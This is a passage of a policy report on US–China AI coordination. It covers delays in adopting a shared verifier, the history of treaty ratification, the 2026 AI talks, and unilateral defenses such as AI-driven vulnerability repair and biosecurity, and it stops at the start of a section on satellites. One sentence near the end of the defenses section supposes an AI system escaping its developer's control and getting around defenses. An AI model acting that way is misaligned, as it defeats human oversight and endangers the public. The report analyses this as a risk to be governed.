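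Chinese officials can adopt an approved domestic model quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by February the Futian district of Shenzhen was using DeepSeek-based assistants for routine administration. Here a local government chose a Chinese product for ordinary office tasks, so the case is comparable at most to GenAI.mil's unclassified service.

Chinese law also requires systems that handle state secrets to pass an inspection before anyone uses them. This inspection is roughly equivalent to an American authorization to operate. Public sources don't show how long these inspections take or how often leaders waive them.

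Procurement notices cannot fill this gap because they give the date a supplier won a contract, but usually not the date soldiers started using the product. The most secret purchases never appear in them. It is also unclear who in China would have to approve an inspection device, since the military, the security services and civilian regulators could each demand a role in the decision.

These unknowns could only make joint adoption slower than the American evidence suggests, because the governments can't start using a shared verifier until the slower one is ready.

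### Do these delays apply to a shared verifier?

The American record supports the premise that governments have long adoption lags, but most of it concerns tools that no rival helped to design.

| Duration | How well it applies to a shared verifier |
|---|---|
| Budget planning begins 18 months before the fiscal year | Directly, if the verifier needs new money from the ordinary budget |
| Six to nine months for permission to collect some kinds of information from the public | Possibly, if the government surveys many data center owners about their chips |
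| Less than a month to over four years to award a contract | As a rough range, since buying weapons differs from buying monitoring equipment |
| 223 days from the plan for Grok to its arrival on GenAI.mil | Only as an analogy, because no rival had to approve Grok |
| About seven months to replace Claude | Only as an analogy, because the users, data and classified computers were already in place |

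The 2018 law that Hegseth used against Anthropic in the Washington case lets the Pentagon exclude products that could expose it to risks such as spying or sabotage. A device that Chinese engineers helped design would be a much more obvious target for such a law than Claude was. American officials would have to decide explicitly that the agreement was worth the risk, and Chinese officials would probably face the same question about American parts.

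Frequent updates are also less useful in a verifier than in an assistant, where the 30-day target makes sense because a newer model usually does better work. If a verifier's software changes every month, both governments have to repeat at least part of their checks, including the certification that it leaks no secrets. They would probably do better to freeze one version and replace it on an agreed schedule. This would require fewer approvals but give cheaters more time to study the frozen version.

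In other ways a verifier could be easier to approve. GenAI.mil serves three million people, while a verifier might have a few hundred trained users. Its job could also be narrow enough for testers to examine it more thoroughly than a general assistant. If it monitored commercial data centers, most of the equipment might never connect to a classified network. Each government would need to authorize only the computers that analyzed the results and any equipment near military work. Governments could therefore shorten this stage by keeping military computing in separate buildings.

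If leaders support the work and money is already available, the American share could plausibly take about a year. The Maven replacement took less than half a year, but it built on years of earlier work, and a new kind of device would start with much less. Without that support, getting a budget alone could take almost two years. The difference between these cases is mostly political priority, so long adoption lags are not a fixed property of governments.

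The same priorities favor tools that one government can use alone. Hegseth's strategy lists seven leading projects, including AI-enabled battle management and a plan to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." None of the seven is about arms control or verification. The Pentagon can measure its progress on these projects each month and waive its own rules when they cause delays. It could also waive the American tests that protect American secrets, but not the tests China needs before it trusts a verification device. An agency could therefore be using a new AI system to plan attacks while the device meant to verify limits on such systems still awaits a rival's approval.

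## Ratification and other domestic approval

A government that buys and clears a verifier has secured approval only from its executive branch. If the verifier will be used under a treaty, the state must also consent to be bound by that treaty, which usually requires a vote by politicians who did not negotiate it.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

When leaders sign a treaty, they fix its wording and declare that they intend to join. A signature alone rarely obliges a state to carry the treaty out, though under international law a signatory is expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the state's final consent. A two-party treaty usually enters into force when the parties exchange ratification documents, while a treaty among many states usually needs a minimum number of ratifications. Inspections normally start only after the treaty enters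 into force.

In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions or leave a treaty waiting for decades.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must approve political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. It has about 170 members, normally meets every two months, and decides by majority. Communist Party leaders settle the outcome before the vote, so the bargaining happens in private among agencies.

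In Russia, both chambers of parliament pass a ratification law by majority, and the president signs it. The process can be quick when the president controls parliament. In October 2023 the lower house voted 415 to 0 to give final approval to a law revoking Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and President Putin signed it about two weeks later.

### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains both with the rival and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the deals that a country's domestic groups would approve. A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

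Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year inspectors may visit each side's data centers. A treaty with 8 visits would win over 51 senators, but winning over 67, a two-thirds majority, would take 13 visits. China's security services will tolerate at most 12. Any number from 8 to 12 would work if ratification needed only a simple majority, but no number works under the two-thirds rule, even if both presidents want a deal. If a better verifier gave the 67th senator enough confidence with only 10 visits, the two sides could settle on 10, 11 or 12.

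In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests. President Kennedy's negotiators wanted seven, and they had to satisfy the Senate as well as the Soviets. The governments eventually banned only the kinds of test that they could detect from outside.

A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the Senate will never accept its terms, but it also makes the negotiations more likely to fail. Putnam distinguished deliberately breaking a promise from being unable to get it ratified, and called the latter involuntary defection. A rival may be able to use a verifier to catch deliberate defection, but not to learn how the Senate will vote.

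### How long ratification has taken

| Treaty | Signed | Entered into force | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | 2 months | Little delay |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 3, 1974 | December 11, 1990 | 16 years, 5 months | Domestic politics and poor relations, with real doubts about verification |
| START II | January 3, 1993 | Never | – | Worsening relations, which hardened the Russian parliament |
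| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 13, 1993 | April 29, 1997 | 4 years, 3 months | Domestic approval in 65 countries |
| New START | April 8, 2010 | February 5, 2011 | 10 months | Domestic politics in the United States |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | Not yet | Over 30 years | Domestic politics and verification doubts at first, then also poor relations |

START II would have made deep cuts in American and Russian nuclear weapons. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but Russian legislators objected to NATO's expansion and to American plans for missile defense. They approved it in 2000 on conditions that the United States never met. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left an older treaty that limited missile defenses.

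The Chemical Weapons Convention required a two-year wait, so it could not enter into force before January 1995. It also could not take effect until 180 days after its 65th ratification, which came in October 1996. The US Senate approved it five days before it took effect, after a long dispute in which critics argued that inspectors could not detect small stocks of chemical weapons.

The lack of verification was a reason to ratify New START, another nuclear treaty, quickly, because American inspections in Russia had stopped when the previous treaty expired in December 2009. Much of the delay came from senators who wanted commitments to modernize American nuclear weapons and protect missile defense.

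The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the clearest case of rejection. In October 1999 the Senate voted largely on party lines, with 48 in favor and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds required. Opponents argued that small tests might escape detection and that the United States might need tests to keep its weapons reliable. The monitoring network has improved greatly since then and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but the Senate has not voted again. The treaty also cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can delay it.

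A treaty with intrusive verification can be ratified quickly. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let each side station inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country, and it entered into force less than six months after it was signed.

These times leave out the negotiations, which took about five years for the Limited Test Ban Treaty and roughly one for New START. They also leave out deals that leaders never signed because they expected to lose the vote at home.

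### How verification doubts held up the 1974 treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's original protocol would have given American analysts the Soviet yields and geological data they needed for more accurate estimates, but the two governments were to exchange this information only on ratification. Senators therefore had to judge, without the data that would have made verification easier, whether the United States could verify the treaty.

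President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, but it never came to a vote in that form. In January 1987 President Reagan asked senators to approve it on the condition that he would not complete ratification until the Soviet Union agreed to better verification. The protocols of June 1990 met that demand, partly thanks to the 1988 experiment. They allowed each side to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons.

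The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990 by 98 votes to 0. The protocols had removed the main public objection, but the Cold War was also ending, and few senators still had a political reason to object. It is therefore unclear from the vote how much the verification tools achieved by themselves.

Governments could avoid this circular problem in an AI treaty by exchanging test data before ratification, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did in 1988.

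### Routes around ratification

Leaders have several ways to start sooner. A US president can make some executive agreements alone and others with a simple majority in both chambers of Congress. Leaders can also make a political commitment, which has no legal force, or announce matching national measures without signing anything.

| Route | Example | Time until it took effect | What happened later |
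|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement by the president alone | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | 10 weeks | Outlasted the Cold War |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Interim agreement limiting missile launchers, 1972 | 4 months | Expired after five years, as planned |
| Political commitment | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 6 months | The United States left in May 2018 |
| Parallel national measures | American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | The Soviet reply came in 8 days | No inspectors checked them |

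An agreement that is not ratified as a treaty can be less durable, as the Iran nuclear deal shows. President Trump left the deal even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He could do so without asking Congress because President Obama had not made it a treaty.

A later president can withdraw from a treaty too. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice, without a Senate vote. But the treaty had lasted 30 years, and supporters in the legislature make a treaty harder to leave.

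An agreement's durability matters especially for verification because a government cannot take back what it discloses. If it shows a rival where its data centers are and the agreement collapses two years later, the rival still has that information. A government that doubts the agreement will last therefore has reason to disclose less to inspectors.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

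The United States and China have used only the informal routes. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because the dialogue was staffed by generalist officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. The new administration's different priorities may have mattered as much.

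After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced a new dialogue with the United States. Washington issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The newsletter also quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favored exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods but warned that China would not accept frameworks defined by the United States alone. Cai's comments are a clue to China's win-set, though Cai does not speak for the government.

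Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders' earlier discussion of guardrails had still led to no signed agreement by September. On the day of the next summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The summit nevertheless produced two written commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House text is nearly the same, but it uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, and puts the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

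In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not include this. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still left unclear who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident, and what either side should do after a warning. Without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

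Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The same day, Euronews reported that Trump opposed worldwide AI rules (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

| Subject | In writing | Spoken only, or left open |
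|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September texts | A shared agenda |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September texts | Staff, threshold and required response |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's November account, as a remark by Xi | How to do it |
| Humans in military decisions | Absent from China's November account | Bessent's television interview on November 20 |
| "Joint guardrails" | Absent from China's November account | Trump's remark |

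China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, with nothing on military decisions.

Bessent described the understanding on military AI in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later says no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover an automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles, but the second might not. Negotiators would have to choose one before engineers could design a way to check compliance.

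None of these commitments required a vote in the Senate or the Standing Committee, so ratification cannot explain why they have so little substance. A lack of political will is the better explanation so far. Presidents Trump and Xi could have signed a more detailed executive agreement in September, but Trump had said beforehand that he did not want one. They could still sign one in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

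### The agencies that must carry it out

Even willing presidents need officials who can turn a promise into routine work. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can make decisions about them.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Energy Department laboratories | Research institutes, many in a network called CnAISDA |
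| Security | National Security Agency, National Cyber Director, cyber defense agency | State and public security ministries, the military |
| Industry and technology controls | Commerce Department | Industry ministry, planning commission, internet regulator |
| Diplomacy | Treasury and State Departments | Foreign and commerce ministries |

Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of his trade negotiations, but his small staff has little experience with AI. CAISI has the most expertise in testing models. The leading American companies voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot stop a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations.

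An executive order that month created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Companies can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release.

China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. CnAISDA is a network and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. The internet regulator controls which generative AI services may reach the public. The diplomats who would negotiate with the United States cannot give orders to the regulator, the planning commission or the military, and an agreement on data center inspections would need all of them to cooperate.

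The Energy Department may be the easiest place to start. Its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024, and neither country wants dangerous nuclear knowledge to spread. Asia Society expects the two governments to need at least one to two years to build even a loose set of technical channels and confidence-building measures. It says weak bureaucracy may be the more immediate constraint, though distrust and competition remain fundamental.

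### Whether a verifier needs ratification

A verification tool creates no obligation by itself, so its legal effect depends on how governments use it. Two governments could test one together under an executive agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 with methods for measuring nuclear explosions. Companies could also let inspectors in voluntarily, much as they now let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models.

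A US law dating from 1961 bars the government from making binding commitments to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" unless it does so by treaty or Congress passes a law authorizing it. The 1961 law would probably cover a binding agreement to restrict military AI. It might not cover an agreement limited to commercial AI training, but the president would still need legal authority to make companies comply.

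Even a ratified treaty may have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Waiting for that law can add years. In 1998 the United States signed an agreement giving international nuclear inspectors wider access to its civilian sites. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the agreement took effect in January 2009. No rival was delaying it, and nobody treated it as urgent.

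The owner of a private data center could also refuse entry. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that inspectors have a warrant if an American company does not consent. A judge can issue an administrative warrant for a routine visit to a declared plant. A challenge inspection, which another member requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A court delay of several days would matter more at a data center, where staff can delete files in minutes, than at a chemical plant, which is hard to clean completely.

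The Senate also insisted that no chemical samples collected in the United States go to a foreign laboratory. If it approved a verifier for AI but set the same condition on data center records, it could weaken the verifier, because the two governments could not analyze American records at a shared facility abroad and China might demand the same exemption.

Chinese companies have less power to refuse their own government, but they do not always comply. Asia Society notes that they have reportedly resisted early official attempts to list their data holdings. The security ministries are a more serious obstacle because they could object to any visit by foreigners.

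Inspecting some data centers would also require a third government's permission. Chinese companies rent computing power overseas, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in the week of the Shenzhen summit. If a Chinese company trained a model in a data center rented abroad, inspectors would need permission from that country's government and probably from the building's owner, neither of which had signed the agreement.

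## Defenses that one party can deploy alone

The last premise of the argument that harms come first is that the benefits of coordination require joint adoption. One-party defenses challenge this premise because a government, company or household can deploy them without a rival's consent. For example, American hospitals can repair their software without approval from Chinese officials.

A defense that one party can deploy alone may still need many organizations within that party to adopt it. A patch for widely used software protects only the hospitals that install it, and an attacker can look for one that hasn't. These defenses therefore also take time to spread, but each hospital is safer as soon as it installs the patch, even if the others haven't.

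### How AI finds and repairs software flaws

An automated system first looks for possible flaws in a program, either by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. It then confirms the flaw by producing an input that reliably triggers it, traces the flaw to its cause, and rewrites the faulty lines. Finally, it tries the same input again and runs the program's ordinary tests to check that the flaw is gone and everything else still works.

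DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest from 2023 to 2025 to see whether machines could do all this without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, describes how teams built fully autonomous systems around language models and ran them on real software projects in which the organizers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists together found 54 of the 70 flaws in August 2025 and repaired 43. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

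DARPA's written account gives higher rates, with 86% of the flaws found and 68% repaired. These rates fit the same counts, 54 found and 43 repaired, if the total was 63, so the agency may have dropped seven flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11, all in Java programs and none in C, a language used for a lot of older and more basic software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 more flaws in over 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

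Google's repair agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code (TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*). Google has since connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service, so that some C and C++ projects receive a tested fix along with the report of a flaw. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google engineers still review every fix. The service sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code.

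OpenAI's program also relies on people. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked full time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. They soon found hundreds of security issues and completed dozens of repairs, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

### The early release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start by offering its model Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or run essential software, without releasing it to the public. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

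Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results.

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
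| Repaired in the official version | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws therefore had a known repair. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the repair. The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so false alarms do not explain the low repair rate. Anthropic reported more than half of the 5,087 flaws directly, without an outside check, partly because some maintainers asked for this.

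In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep a flaw secret until a repair exists, and it publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can check the details against it later. The hashes don't show how serious the unpublished flaws are. VulnCheck also found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so some of Anthropic's work duplicated what others had done.

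### From discovery to installation

Most of the time goes into work that people do after the AI has found a flaw. A security firm has to reproduce the flaw and write a report, and then a maintainer has to understand the report, design a fix and release it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies that repair their own code skip much of this work. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

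The PHP flaws of October 2026 illustrate the later steps. In August, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a flaw (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). PHP's maintainers and several companies then spent about two months confirming two flaws, writing fixes and preparing other protections. Details leaked just before the release. The maintainers warned users on October 20 and released the fixes the next day at 13:30 UTC (Rijo, 2026, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*).

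Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution against two PHP vulnerabilities (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). The flaws had existed for more than a decade, and OpenAI believes that AI found them before attackers did (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*).

Greig quotes a researcher who thought an owner who knew where all their PHP was running could update it in an afternoon. But the researcher estimated that about half of PHP websites use versions too old to receive the fixes, and that often nobody maintains them. Faster repair tools won't help those sites until somebody replaces the software or shuts it down.

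OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage procedure for such flaws, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarizes:

1. A small group confirms the flaw and tests a fix.
2. Organizations that protect many others, such as hosting companies, get early warning.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. The fix becomes public, and the group helps people install it.

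Early warning lets organizations install fixes sooner, but each additional organization warned might leak the secret. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance speed and secrecy. It has also sketched a system that would continuously scan the whole internet and either alert a site's owner or repair the site.

### The cost of hurried patching

Updates can break working systems. This worry grew in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service failed, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for over four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had trouble within days. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that many organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had uncovered, and that this patching can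 cause new glitches.

Only the NSA's outage has been officially linked to that race. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after being patched for the PHP flaws, including at the NSA. The agency said its internal classified network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both statements could be true if the maintenance included those patches.

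Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage and partly blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers were responsible. The November outages are weak evidence that hurried patching is causing widespread damage, though they show how much a faulty update can disrupt. Operators of power grids and air traffic systems have good reason to test a patch before installing it, even while attackers are studying the patch.

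### Proving that software has no flaws of a certain kind

Patching removes flaws one at a time, while a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of up to 64 characters. If it accepts a longer name, the extra characters may overwrite other data and let an attacker take control. Tests cover only the names somebody tried, but a proof can show that the program never writes past the 64th character, whatever the name.

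Engineers start with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. They then need a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects false ones, so an AI can write the proof even if nobody trusts the AI.

The method has worked on real machines. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's program plan for the British research agency ARIA, cites an earlier DARPA project in which proven components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system. Its original proof covered only about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, according to a 2009 paper by Klein and colleagues. ARIA hopes that large teams of AI agents can reduce the labor enough to make such proofs practical for much bigger systems, and will fund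 this work until the end of 2027.

A proof guarantees only what the specification covers. Hospital software that never overwrites memory could still show a patient's records to the wrong person if nobody specified who may see them. The proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware, and users need evidence that it applies to the software they are running. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Owners of old systems would still have to install the proven replacements.

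ARIA's change of plan is relevant to the premise about substitutes. In 2024 it hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified safeguards. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and ARIA had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because it expected joint adoption to take too long.

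### Biological defenses

Some biological defenses protect a country that adopts them alone, while others depend heavily on what its neighbors do.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. One country can require this of its own companies, but an attacker might order from a company abroad or do all the work there. Screening can also fail where companies already use it. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. AI makes screening harder because it can design proteins that work like known toxins but have unfamiliar sequences. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that improved screening software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

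Surveillance can detect an outbreak that screening failed to prevent. Laboratories already test wastewater for particular germs. Metagenomic surveillance instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a germ that nobody thought to look for. If infections double every three days, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 1,000 is infected gives ten more days of warning than one that detects it when one in 100 is infected. A country can monitor its own cities and arriving aircraft without anyone's permission. But a warning has little value unless hospitals, vaccine makers and officials can act on it.

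Air disinfection works without anyone having to identify the germ. Filters remove airborne particles, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate germs in the air. In a room-sized test chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that lamps emitting far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, cut airborne bacteria by about 98%. Real buildings have more people and less even airflow, so the benefit there will probably be smaller. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others, an outbreak will shrink if just over a third of infections are prevented, but if each would infect three, the share needed rises to just over two-thirds.

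| Defense | Protection for a country that adopts it alone | Effect of a gap abroad |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Partial, mainly against attackers who depend on domestic suppliers | Can undo much of the benefit |
| Wastewater and metagenomic surveillance | Earlier warning of germs that reach the country | Delays the warning |
| Air disinfection | Slower spread in equipped buildings | Brings in more infections, but the equipment still works |

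### Defensive acceleration and societal adaptation

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a general strategy of this kind, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that people should deliberately speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, rather than slowing or speeding up all technology. His examples include secure software, better indoor air and tools for judging information. He argues that when defense is easier, people can stay safe without giving great power to a central authority, and he prefers defenses that individuals and small groups can run themselves.

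*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that as more developers learn to build the same AI capability, it gets harder for developers and governments to limit what AI systems can do and who has them. Societies should therefore also reduce the harm that a widely available capability causes. The paper divides the ways of doing so into avoidance, defense and remedy. For an attack on a hospital's computers, avoidance could mean deterring the attackers with the threat of prosecution, defense could mean blocking the attack, and remedy could mean restoring the records from backups.

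Remedies are easy to overlook in a comparison of arrival times. A hospital that can restore its records in an hour may suffer little even if an attacker gets in long before any treaty exists.

### Tools that also help attackers

The most obvious objection is that a tool that finds flaws so they can be fixed also helps attackers find them. In May, Anthropic itself wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos. Limiting access to selected users can also fail immediately, as it did when outsiders got into Mythos on the day of its limited release.

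Defenders have some advantages. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and they often have source code and test systems that attackers lack. They can also start searching before a model becomes public. A fixed flaw stays fixed unless somebody reintroduces it, so the number of flaws in stable software can fall.

Defenders who use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers do may have to repair nearly all of them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that current AI can find, and an attacker finds ten of them at random. If defenders have repaired 80 of the 100, there is still a 90% chance that at least one of the attacker's ten works. If they have repaired 99, the chance is 10%. A modest head start can therefore leave attackers with plenty of usable flaws, particularly when new code keeps adding flaws and better models keep finding more. The case for this defense is much stronger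 for browsers and large cloud services, whose makers can repair flaws and install updates quickly, than for servers that nobody maintains.

The objection doesn't apply to every defense. Attackers gain little from backups, air filters or a proof that a program is sound.

### When defenses frighten a rival

Another objection comes from international relations. In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. They respond by arming, and everyone may end up worse off.

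A state that builds a missile shield might appear to its rival to be preparing a first strike. A shield that can stop ten missiles is of little use against an attack with 100. But if the state struck first and destroyed 90 of its rival's 100 missiles, the shield could stop the ten that remained. Similarly, a country with very secure networks could launch a cyberattack with less fear of retaliation, and a country that secretly vaccinated its army against a rare germ might appear to be planning an attack with that germ.

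Defensive cyber work can also give governments knowledge of software flaws that are not yet public. OpenAI and its partners involved several American agencies in the PHP response, and since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Each government might suspect the other of using such flaws before they become public. OpenAI's idea of a system that repairs websites by itself would be especially alarming if the system entered foreign servers without permission, because their owners could not easily tell a repair from a break-in.

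The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mild when defense is easier than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Governments can use these two conditions to choose among defenses. Air disinfection protects people without helping anyone attack, though it could make a country less afraid of its own biological weapon. Governments can reduce suspicion by publishing fixes promptly and sharing vaccines. A patch for open-source software protects Chinese users as well as American ones, so neither country gains a lasting advantage if both install it.

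The trust formula from Katzke and Futerman's model shows both effects. With payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, a state must be at least 50% confident that its rival will cooperate before it does so itself. If better defenses limit the damage a cheating rival can do, and so raise the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. But if the same defenses also make cheating safer, raising the payoff for defecting alone from 8 to 9, the threshold returns to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

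### What defenses can delay

One-party defenses can delay harm from criminals and small groups, and reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. They are most useful where one owner controls the whole system or where each adopter benefits separately, as with power companies, browsers and hospital air. Governments can also spend money on protecting the targets whose failure would kill people. Attackers may then have to wait much longer before they can cause a blackout, even if they can still break into thousands of old websites.

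In the earlier invented example, harm became possible at month 14 and coordination at month 42. For coordination to come first, defenses would have to hold off the fastest capable attacker for 28 more months. That seems possible for some attacks on well-maintained systems, but much less so for every kind of attack at once.

Defenses cannot remove the main reason for a pact between the United States and China. If one government fears that the other is secretly building superintelligence, patching its own software does not help it find out whether the project exists, and may not protect it if the project succeeds. Patches also may not stop an AI system that escapes its developer's control and is capable enough to find ways around defenses built for human attackers. To address these dangers, governments need limits on what both sides build.

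In a January 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin accepted that defenses may not be enough and described a fallback that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time, to give people time to prepare. This would require control over chips in every major AI country, and therefore the kind of agreement that one-party defenses are meant to do without.

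## Monitoring without the other side's consent

A government that cannot send inspectors into a rival's data centers can still monitor them with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known in arms control treaties as national technical means. It can also gather intelligence from spies, defectors, intercepted messages and hacked computers. Private groups can do open-source monitoring, using public or commercially available information such as building permits, news reports and satellite images. These methods don't require the rival to adopt anything, so they could substitute for some joint verification.

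### Satellites and the first limits on strategic weapons

In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, pictures from the first spy satellites had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

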